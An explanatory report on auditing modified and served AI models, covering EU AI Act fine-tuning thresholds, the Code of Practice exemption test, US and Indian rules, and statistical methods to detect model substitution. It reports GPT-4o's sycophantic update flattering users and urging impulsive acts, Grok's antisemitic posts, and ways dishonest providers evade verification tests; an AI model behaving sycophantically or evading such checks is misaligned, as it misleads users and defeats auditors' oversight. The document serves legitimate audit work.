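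In the guidelines, the one-third figure is only "indicative". The test is significant change, and each case needs its own assessment, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the figure as if it were the whole test. Someone could therefore still argue that a customer significantly changed the systemic risk by stripping out a model's refusals, even if the customer used very little computing power. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

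It is also unclear who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's online service, because the customer chooses the data but the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. A footnote in the guidelines leaves this to case-by-case assessment, with control over the weights as an important factor. On that reasoning, the 280 fine-tuned variants in the example might count as the provider's own later development. They would then be part of the parent model's lifecycle, so the provider would have to include them in its continuing risk assessment, however small the training jobs were. If the customers instead downloaded published weights and trained them on their own machines, the one-third test would apply to each customer.

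A modifier that does become a provider has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full duties of risk assessment and security.

### How far ordinary fine-tuning falls below the threshold

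For large language models of the standard "dense" design, which use all their weights for every token (a word or part of a word), the European Commission gives an approximate formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (weights) and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for each token, and engineers usually count only these active parameters in the formula, although the guidelines do not cover this.

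Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens. This takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 operations. The customer probably doesn't know how much computing power the original training took, because providers of closed models rarely publish it. If the customer can't estimate it either, and the original model has systemic risk, the guidelines substitute a threshold of one third of 10^25 operations. That is about 3.3 × 10^24, or roughly 550,000 times as many operations as the fine-tuning takes.

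| Training on a model with 100 billion active parameters | Operations | Distance from the substitute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 6 × 10^18 | About 550,000 times below |
| 280 such jobs added together | 1.7 × 10^21 | About 2,000 times below |
| 10 million examples of 1,000 tokens each, one pass | 6 × 10^21 | About 550 times below |
| 5.6 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | Reaches it |

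The third row uses the largest number of examples that Google accepted for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the customer knew that the original training had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^26 operations and the job in the first row would be about 17 million times too small. Training an adapter takes somewhat less computing power than the formula gives, because the original weights don't need updating.

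The computing power used in reinforcement fine-tuning is harder to count, because the model generates several responses to each prompt. The guidelines include computing power used to generate private synthetic data, even data that the developer later discards, so the responses probably count. Evaluations do not count, and neither does training a separate model to score the responses. Providers can choose their own estimation method if they expect to be within 30% of the true figure, a margin that makes no practical difference to a job hundreds of thousands of times below the threshold.

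One reason for the Commission to choose computing power is that a company can estimate it without running any safety tests. It also rises with both the size of the model and the amount of new data. The threshold is a fraction of the computing power used in the original training, so it doesn't penalise customers for choosing a larger model. It also spares thousands of small firms paperwork designed for AI developers. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

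The threshold's weakness is that computing power measures the amount of training, not its content. Training on ten million tokens of insurance letters takes the same computing power as training on ten million tokens of compliance with harmful requests, and researchers have found that small fine-tunes can change a model's behaviour. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will affect systemic risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. An auditor can reasonably ask a provider that sells fine-tuning how it expects customers' training to affect its safeguards, and how it tested that expectation.

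### What changed in 2026

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

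The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, has applied since 27 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, it postpones the rules for high-risk systems and bans certain systems that produce sexual imagery, among other changes. None of the changes Mondaq describes alters the one-third test. The same update mentions guidelines on general-purpose AI published on 18 July 2026, which is probably a slip for the Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025. The Commission has said it will revise those guidelines as technology and experience require, so anyone relying on the one-third figure should check that it still applies.

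### When a new purpose matters more than new weights

None of the 1,700 deployments with new prompts and tools comes near the threshold, because the customers did no training. They can still fall under the Act's rules on AI systems. A company that builds a model into a product may be the provider of an AI system, and a system used in areas such as employment, education or critical infrastructure can count as high-risk.

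Under Article 25 of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. These include a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The retailer would take on these duties if it rewrote the system prompt of its help-desk deployment and used it to rank job applicants, even though the weights would stay the same. For most hiring systems the provider can carry out the assessment itself, so the rule doesn't guarantee an independent audit.

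Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. It makes an exception for systems that go on learning after release, if the provider planned the changes and assessed them in advance. The exception works much like the change control plans the FDA approves for medical devices.

These duties will apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Mondaq adds that systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though the position of public authorities is somewhat uncertain. An employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool without a new assessment until it made a significant design change. The date and extent of each redesign would become important evidence, which is a good reason to keep old prompts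 and tool settings.

### The Code of Practice's "similarly safe or safer" test

Providers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of this code. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the Act's systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

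The Code normally requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, including tests by independent external evaluators. A provider can skip the external tests if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that already has an acceptable record. The provider makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might still need external tests for cyberattacks even if it can skip them for biological weapons.

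The provider first chooses a safe reference model. This model must either have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, or have completed the Code's full assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. An older model therefore does not need to have gone through the full assessment. The provider must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models, and for any other model if the provider has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights. The provider must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

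The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The provider looks for ways in which the new model could cause the harm in question, and does not reasonably foresee any that differ materially from those for the reference model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
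3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has risen.

If the provider is unsure about the measurements or lacks information about the reference model, it must allow a wide enough safety margin. A model that passes is exempt from external evaluation for that risk, but the exemption does not extend to the provider's internal evaluations. (The Code has one other exemption, for providers that search properly for a qualified external evaluator and can't find one.)

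The reference model can lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows that its risks are not acceptable. The provider then has six months to find another reference model that the newer model can match, or to complete every part of the assessment it skipped. That is a long time for customers if the reference model lost its status because of a newly discovered danger. An auditor who relies on the exemption should record which reference model supports it and suspend the related conclusion as soon as that model loses its status.

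Passing the test also isn't an audit finding, because the provider itself decides whether the conditions hold. A reader told that a variant was "similarly safe or safer" should ask for the benchmark scores and the list of known differences.

### What light benchmarks can miss

The second condition covers a model's capabilities, but customers may be more interested in how it tends to behave. If fine-tuning on insurance letters made a model slightly worse at programming and much more willing to answer dangerous questions, its general benchmark scores would fall, which would count in its favour under this condition.

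A capability benchmark sometimes reveals such a change. If the variant answers questions that the parent model refuses, its score may go up. But many benchmarks contain no such questions, because their designers want to measure knowledge without interference from refusals.

It is also hard to show with a small benchmark that two models score equally. If a model answers 60% of 500 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points from chance alone. When two such scores are compared as independent samples, the difference between them has a 95% margin of error of about six points either way. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers question by question usually narrows that margin. Even so, a provider that uses only a few hundred questions should hesitate to call its margin of error negligible.

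The third condition covers tendencies and safeguards, but only differences that the provider knows about or has other reasonable grounds to suspect. If the provider never measures refusals in the variant, it may have no difference to report. The condition is needed for cases like the 20 deployments with relaxed safeguards. They have the same weights as the parent, so they would score the same on benchmarks run without filters. If a provider treated them as separate models, they could easily pass the second condition, and only the third would cover the change in safeguards.

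Other parts of the Code partly make up for this. In a full assessment, the provider must test its safeguards under attack, including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. It must also test the model with the tools and supporting software that customers are likely to use, as far as it knows about them, which matters for the 1,700 configured variants. Throughout the model's life, the provider also runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a change in who can use the model or what it can access. A provider could include the launch of a fine-tuning service among these points.

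For a fine-tuned variant, the simplest remedy is to add a behavioural comparison to the capability benchmarks. The provider would give the parent and the variant the same harmful requests, along with harmless ones that sound similar, and compare the answers. Light benchmarks are enough to detect a rise in capability, but they shouldn't be the only evidence that the variant still behaves like its parent.

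### American laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure and does not require an independent audit. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the count includes any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

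SB 53 largely lets the developer decide when a version is "substantially modified", but a large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides. An auditor can use this explanation as a criterion. If the hypothetical provider's framework treated the removal of cybersecurity filters as a substantial modification, the auditor could check whether the provider published a report before releasing the 20 relaxed deployments. If the framework mentioned only new weights, the auditor could still point out what it leaves out.

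Customers who fine-tune are very unlikely to have duties of their own under SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power a person has used or intends to use, and the threshold is about 17 million times the 6 × 10^18 operations in the example job.

New York's RAISE Act originally used different definitions. The version passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered a smaller model made from one of these by distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The EU guidelines, by contrast, do not count the parent's training when a developer distils a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it largely along California's lines, so auditors should use the amended text.

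Two other Californian bills deal mainly with who may certify or audit AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have allowed the state to designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register could help customers find a qualified auditor.

Anyone applying another American measure, such as Illinois SB 315 or the federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), should check the same details: whose computing power counts towards the threshold, whether a modified version triggers a duty, and who decides whether a modification is large enough to do so.

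### Sharing one audit between employers

New York City has experience with audits that many customers share. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people or gives them high scores, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

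Many employers buy the same tool, so the city's rules allow an auditor to pool their data. An employer can rely on the shared audit only if it contributed data from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool. When there is too little historical data for a meaningful analysis, the auditor can use test data and explain why.

The rule ensures that the sample includes an established user's own results, but pooling can hide them. Suppose ten employers each contribute records for 100 men and 100 women. At nine, the tool selects 40 men and 40 women. The tenth has set it up differently, and there it selects 40 men and 20 women. Across all ten, the tool selects 40% of men and 38% of women, an impact ratio of 0.95. The tenth employer can publish that pooled figure even though its own ratio is 0.5.

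An auditor of the hypothetical provider could copy the requirement to contribute data and improve on it by reporting results for each type of configuration, or at least the range of results across customers. The first-time user is in a weaker position because it relies entirely on other employers' results, and it should check its own as soon as it has enough records.

A California lawsuit has also raised this problem. Derek Mobley, a job applicant over 40, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, claiming that its screening tools discriminated against him. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed him to pursue the claim that Workday was liable as an agent of those employers. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

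In *Mobley v. Workday*, the company argued that the applicants' situations were too different for a collective case because employers used its features in different ways. The judge decided that the applicants had enough in common at that stage, because they all challenged Workday's use of AI to score, sort, rank or screen candidates. In July 2025 she also included applicants processed with features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired, although Workday argued that those features were a separate product.

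The decision was procedural. The judge applied a lenient standard and did not find that the tools discriminated or that they behaved alike at every employer. But the decision means a provider can't count on differences between customers' set-ups to stop claims involving different customers from being combined. A provider that tells customers one audit covers them all will also find it awkward to argue in court that their deployments have little in common.

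### What customers have to test themselves

Two sets of guidance from 2026 put more responsibility on customers. The first, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security standards for cloud services. Under these guidelines, auditors should confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its provider's audits. At least once a year, the customer should have an independent assessment that includes its own configuration of the AI service. It should also plan audits according to risk and respond to significant changes, including updates or retraining by the provider.

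The detailed checks cover the layers that customers control. An auditor looks at how the customer stores and versions its prompts and fine-tuning parameters, and whether it tests for prompt injection. The customer should run regular red-team exercises on its application's inputs and outputs, with testers attacking the system to find weaknesses. It should also have a way to review a provider's new model version and return to the old one if something goes wrong.

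Duties under this framework depend on a company's role. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) classifies companies that develop, train and distribute fine-tuned models as model providers. If the insurer in the example sold its claims model to other insurers, it would probably be a model provider, even though its training fell far short of the EU's one-third test. If it used the model only for its own letters, the customer guidance would fit better. The framework is voluntary, so neither classification changes the insurer's legal duties.

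India's national cybersecurity agency, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), published the second set of guidance, on auditing AI security, on 4 November 2026. According to The Legal 500's *CERT-In's AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026), it covers models that an organisation buys or uses through an online service as well as those it builds. The organisation scores each AI system from one to four on eight factors, such as autonomy, sensitivity of data and how easily harm can be reversed. The scores place the system in a tier, which determines the assessment.

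| Tier | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 1, low | Self-assessment or a basic internal review |
| 2, moderate | An independent audit at least once a year |
| 3, high | An independent audit, with security testing and a fuller assessment of risk and impact |
| 4, critical | The most intensive checks, including continuous monitoring and yearly red-team exercises |

The rules here classify the system in use, so two customers with identical weights can end up in different tiers. Adding a tool can also move a deployment to a higher tier. The Legal 500 reports that some features override the overall score, including privileged access to an organisation's live computer systems. A security firm that gave its deployment such access might therefore need an independent audit even if it had not changed the weights.

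The initial rating ignores safeguards, because organisations can't claim a lower tier simply by having controls in place. This prevents a customer from using untested filters to avoid an audit, but it also means that removing a filter may not change the tier. For the 20 relaxed deployments, an auditor would have to examine the loosened safeguards directly, because the risk score might not reflect them.

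CERT-In's record-keeping rules would help with that work. The Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* reports that organisations running AI in production must keep an "AI bill of materials" listing the models, datasets, prompts, tools and software behind each system. They must also be able to trace and independently verify changes to prompts and configurations, according to Aryan's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms*. With these records, an auditor could compare a deployment with the parent model layer by layer. If the auditor finds two or more critical problems or gives an unsatisfactory opinion, the organisation needs a fresh audit within three months.

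It is unclear how much of this companies must follow. The Hindustan Times notes that the document names no legal basis, start date or penalty, and Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* describes it as binding only on CERT-In-approved auditors. An auditor can raise a system's risk rating, but The Quint's opinion article *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth* points out that an organisation that rates its own system as low-risk may never be audited by an outsider.

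CERT-In's general cybersecurity rules from July 2025 have a firmer legal basis than the newer AI guidelines. They require an independent audit after every major change to an organisation's digital infrastructure or applications. One example of a major change is a configuration adjustment that affects sensitive data and critical infrastructure (Aryan, 2025, *Cert-In makes annual cybersecurity audit mandatory for companies*). A hospital in India that connected a model to its patient records might therefore have to commission an audit under these rules.

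Together, the European rules and the two sets of guidance suggest the following division of work for a model with systemic risk. Some entries are legal duties and others are only recommendations.

| Change | Provider's work | Customer's work |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the weights | Update the documentation and risk assessment | Repeat its own tests and be ready to return to the old version |
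| The customer changes prompts or tools | Test the parent model with the kinds of tools customers are likely to connect | Record the change, test the application and review its risk rating |
| The customer fine-tunes on the provider's service | Include the variant in its risk assessment if it counts as the modifier | Keep the training settings and test the variant in use |
| The customer fine-tunes published weights | Test how easily further training removes the safeguards | Test the variant, and take on a provider's duties if the change is significant |
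| The provider relaxes safeguards | Assess what the missing safeguards would have prevented | Attack-test its own inputs and outputs |

The fourth row has the largest gap. A customer in the EU can retrain published weights on its own machines with far less than a third of the original computing power. The AI Act does not require the customer to assess the new weights unless the change is significant for some other reason or the use is high-risk.

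## Checking that every customer gets the audited version

A customer who changes nothing can still receive something other than what the auditor tested. The provider may retrain the weights without announcing it, or edit its own system prompt. It may compress the weights to save money, which engineers call quantization, by storing each number with fewer digits. It may send some requests to a different model, or give a small trial group a new version before everyone else. A cloud company that sells the same model may run it on other chips with other software. The version name can stay the same throughout, so the customer has no way of knowing. (With looser safeguards that a customer has asked for, at least both sides know about the difference.)

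Three AI companies described failures of this kind in 2025.

### Anthropic's misrouted requests

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic between servers accidentally sent more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

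The second fault, a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, and could remove the most probable next word from consideration. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

The damage also depended on where the customer bought access. On Amazon's cloud, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004%. The other two faults affected neither cloud.

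As far as Anthropic's account shows, the weights were intact, so an audit of them would have been accurate but would have missed all three faults. An auditor testing the live service could easily have missed them too. If requests are misrouted independently, an auditor needs about 370 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about 1,700 at Amazon's peak rate, and at least 750,000 at Google's. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a long test conversation counts as little more than one try. The affected answer might also look normal. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

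### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In OpenAI's case, the weights themselves changed. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each involving new training. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out a version that turned out to be sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

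OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, a user of "GPT-4o" could therefore have had the old weights, the new weights, or the new weights with the edited prompt. Before the launch, a small trial group had used the new version while everyone else had the old one.

An audit of GPT-4o in March would have described weights that ChatGPT users no longer had by 25 April. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it proactively, so an outside auditor would have had little reason to look again. But a fresh audit might not have caught the sycophancy either. OpenAI's standard tests and the trial results looked good, and no test in its release process measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers did say that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI launched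 it anyway. (It has since promised to announce subtle updates too, and to treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a launch.)

### xAI's instructions to Grok

xAI's failures involved the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 someone changed the prompt without authorisation, and Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review every change, according to IT-Online.

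In July 2025, a code update reactivated old instructions for Grok to reply like a human and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Grok then produced antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the update was live for 16 hours. In the same statement, as quoted by Wccftech, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

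If that is right, an auditor who compared the weights before and after would have found no difference. Testing Grok through xAI's service for developers wouldn't have helped either, because the faulty instructions applied only to the chatbot on X.

The software developer Ian Bicking doubted that a prompt could be the whole explanation. In a comment quoted by Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, he argued that small prompt changes can't push other companies' models into Nazism. This was only an opinion, but an auditor could test it by running the parent model under many careless or hostile system prompts and recording how much its answers change.

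### Resellers in 2026

The 2026 studies of substitution mostly concern resellers. Some customers reach frontier models through unofficial relays, also called shadow APIs, because the official service is too expensive or unavailable in their region. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports widespread substitution among the shadow APIs it audited. *KBF* (2026) tested 28 endpoints (addresses that software sends requests to) on six platforms and found 7 inconsistent with the official version. Most of the seven were advertised as premium closed models. The mismatches justify further investigation but don't prove fraud.

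A provider has no control over what an unofficial reseller serves under its model's name, and an audit of the provider's servers doesn't cover it. This is worse for a customer than the 2025 cases, in which the provider could find and correct the fault.

### Version identifiers and change logs

Providers typically offer "version-pinned" endpoints, which are supposed to keep serving one release. The simplest check is for an auditor to record the identifier returned with each response and compare it with the one in the audit report. This takes a few lines of code, but it relies on the provider's servers to attach the right identifier. A misconfigured server can run a different version and still return the expected identifier.

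Asking the model what it is works even less well. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues used a system prompt to tell three open models that they were Meta's Llama, and the models usually repeated the claim. When asked about their size or compression, models answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

Change logs can cover some of what the label leaves out. Anthropic publishes past system prompts for its Claude chat product, and *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) arranges them so that readers can compare each revision with the next. xAI also publishes prompts on GitHub, where its July 2025 instruction to Grok 4 not to base answers on Elon Musk's stated beliefs appeared as a separate change (Willison, 2025).

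But the instruction about political correctness that xAI blamed for the 16-hour incident was missing from its published history. Willison pointed out that xAI updated the public copy by hand, and urged it to automate the process. An auditor should therefore compare the log with the configuration on the live servers, at least for a sample of dates.

Logs can also be incomplete while engineers are still investigating. Anthropic's log entry for the Claude faults, *Model output quality* (2025), didn't list Opus 3 among the models affected by the second issue until 12 September. According to the entries quoted by Willison (2025), the misrouting ended on 4 September. The later postmortem gives 4 September as the date Anthropic began deploying the fix, which wasn't fully deployed on Amazon's cloud until 18 September. An auditor checking a deployment there would have needed the later date.

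*Real Money, Fake Models* recommends recording the full endpoint address, the claimed version, the date and the price tier, and keeping the raw responses with their response times. An auditor with these records can go back to the evidence when a provider discloses a fault months later.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on labels can compare the answers themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem: could two sets of answers have come from the same model? A single pair of answers can't settle it, because a model normally picks its words partly at random. The test works as follows:

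1. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a trusted reference copy. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token.
3. The auditor averages these counts within the reference answers (R), within the service's answers (S) and between the two groups (B), and calculates D = R + S − 2B.
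4. The auditor shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculates D. If few shuffles produce a D as large as the real one, the two sources probably differ.

Suppose that, out of 50 positions, two reference answers match at 12 on average, two answers from the service match at 16, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 10. Then D = 12 + 16 − (2 × 10) = 8. If one model had written all the answers, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

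In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compression and watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text), so it typically caught the change about three times in four. It caught the mildest compression, which halves the precision of the weights, much less often. It caught fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

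Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies were running for four Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from Meta's published weights at both full and half precision. Eleven endpoints failed, and Perplexity's failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every one. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from Meta's weights as a different company's model was. Each test cost less than a dollar, even on the most expensive endpoint.

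A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why or whether the difference matters. Larger values of D were only moderately associated with larger differences in accuracy on a set of coding problems. An auditor who finds a mismatch still has to repeat the refusal and capability tests on that endpoint.

### When the difference is small or the provider evades the test

Cai and colleagues examined how a dishonest provider might escape detection. It could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model, or it could mix genuine and substitute answers. When 20% of the answers came from a compressed copy, the two-sample test flagged the service no more often than chance. On smaller models, the test caught compression less than 20% of the time even without mixing, well below Gao and colleagues' median. An auditor should therefore use deliberately altered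 copies of the model to measure how well the test works on it before treating a pass as evidence.

Simpler comparisons did no better. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell compressed models' text from the originals', but the classifiers were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Even when the model always chose its most probable word, the commercial services' answers to 100 prompts were never identical to a local copy's, probably because different chips and software round numbers differently.

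Later researchers have tried to make such tests cheaper and better at detecting when only some traffic goes to a substitute model. *KBF* uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, because most models know common facts and even the reference copy answers inconsistently on very obscure ones. Auditing GPT-6 Astra this way costs about $0.67. In simulations, the method caught 95% of cases in which as little as 15% of traffic went to a substitute.

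*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how many queries an audit will need, while *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of the traffic has been substituted. For deployments that act through software, *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model chooses each available tool, which could show a change in behaviour that ordinary text prompts miss.

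An imitation can still fool these methods. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass as another in such tests. This matters with an untrustworthy reseller, but much less with a provider whose servers have gone wrong by accident, as happened at Anthropic.

Rare accidental misrouting is hard to detect because it affects too few answers to change an audit's averages noticeably. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about two of an audit's 250 answers would be affected.

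For a closed model, the auditor also needs a source of reference answers. An auditor of the hypothetical provider could collect them from the audited weights during the audit, then later send the same prompts to every cloud host that sells the model and compare the results. These test requests should leave out the customers' own system prompts. Otherwise the auditor would probably flag most of the 1,700 deployments with changed prompts and tools, and learn nothing about the provider's servers.

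### Comparing token probabilities

Before choosing each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible token. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, known as logprobs. Logprobs carry much more information than the chosen token, because a slight change in the model's weights will usually shift them even when the token stays the same.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor on this. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back and recorded the logprobs. The numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, partly because a server processes several customers' requests together. The researchers therefore averaged each token's logprob over repeated requests, and calculated the mean absolute difference between the averages from two periods:

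S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁(i) − a₂(i)|

Here n is the number of different tokens observed, and a₁(i) and a₂(i) are the average logprobs of token i in the two periods. A shuffling test like the one above shows whether S is too large to be due to chance.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered copies of five small open models, and could detect as little as one step of fine-tuning. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.915, against 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with their method, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. But no method detected LoRA adapters well, so an adapter loaded by mistake could go unnoticed.

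Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They identified nine likely changes across Fireworks' 14 endpoints (2.2 per endpoint per year) and 11 across Chutes' 71 (0.8 per endpoint per year). The method doesn't distinguish between causes, so some of these changes may have been harmless software updates.

The main obstacle is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed OpenAI as returning up to 20 per token and Anthropic as returning none, so this check would probably not have been possible for the Claude faults that August. All of xAI's available models returned logprobs, but a test through the developer service would not have included the prompt that went wrong on X.

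An auditor who holds a copy of the weights doesn't need the service's logprobs. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the reference copy. The test then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among the copy's answers. If both are the same model, the ranks should spread evenly from low to high.

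Another option needs neither logprobs nor weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model's top two candidates for the first token have almost equal scores. The temperature setting, T, controls how random the choice between them is. If their scores differ by Δ, the odds are e^(Δ/T) to 1, so tied tokens each appear half the time. Suppose a small change in the weights makes the scores of two tied tokens differ by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the odds become 1.01 to 1, which would take an enormous number of samples to detect. At 0.001, they become about 22,000 to 1, and one of the two tokens almost never appears.

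To find these prompts, the researchers send each random input three times and keep any that produce different answers. On most commercial services this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They tried the method on 131 endpoints and reported that it cost a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests. The method requires a service that lets the user set a very low temperature.

Hourly testing with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. It therefore makes sense to repeat the test after any positive result, and then run a fuller comparison, before suspending an audit conclusion.

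### Cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation

All of these tests detect signs of a difference, but none can prove which weights produced an answer. In principle, a provider could prove this with cryptography, by attaching to an output a mathematical proof that a particular model produced it, which anyone could verify. But these proofs take a long time to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to produce the proof for one prediction by an image-recognition model with 68 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

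Hardware attestation is more practical. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor designed so that the operator can't secretly alter what runs there. The hardware calculates and signs a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's weights or software. The auditor compares that hash with the one recorded during the audit.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the server produced about 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to return the first token. With a single request, output fell by about 15%. The results may not hold for frontier models. Anthropic says it splits its models across tens of chips or more. It also uses chips from Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia, so it would need an attestation system for each company's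 chips.

The provider has to agree to this, and the customer has to trust the chip maker. The auditor also needs evidence that customers' requests reach the attested servers.

Even then, a matching hash shows only that the approved files are running. If the approved software had contained the compiler bug that affected Claude, the hash would still have matched. Attestation would have exposed the change to Grok only if the hash covered the system prompt. An auditor should therefore ask for a hash that covers the serving software, the provider's standing instructions and the filter settings as well as the weights.

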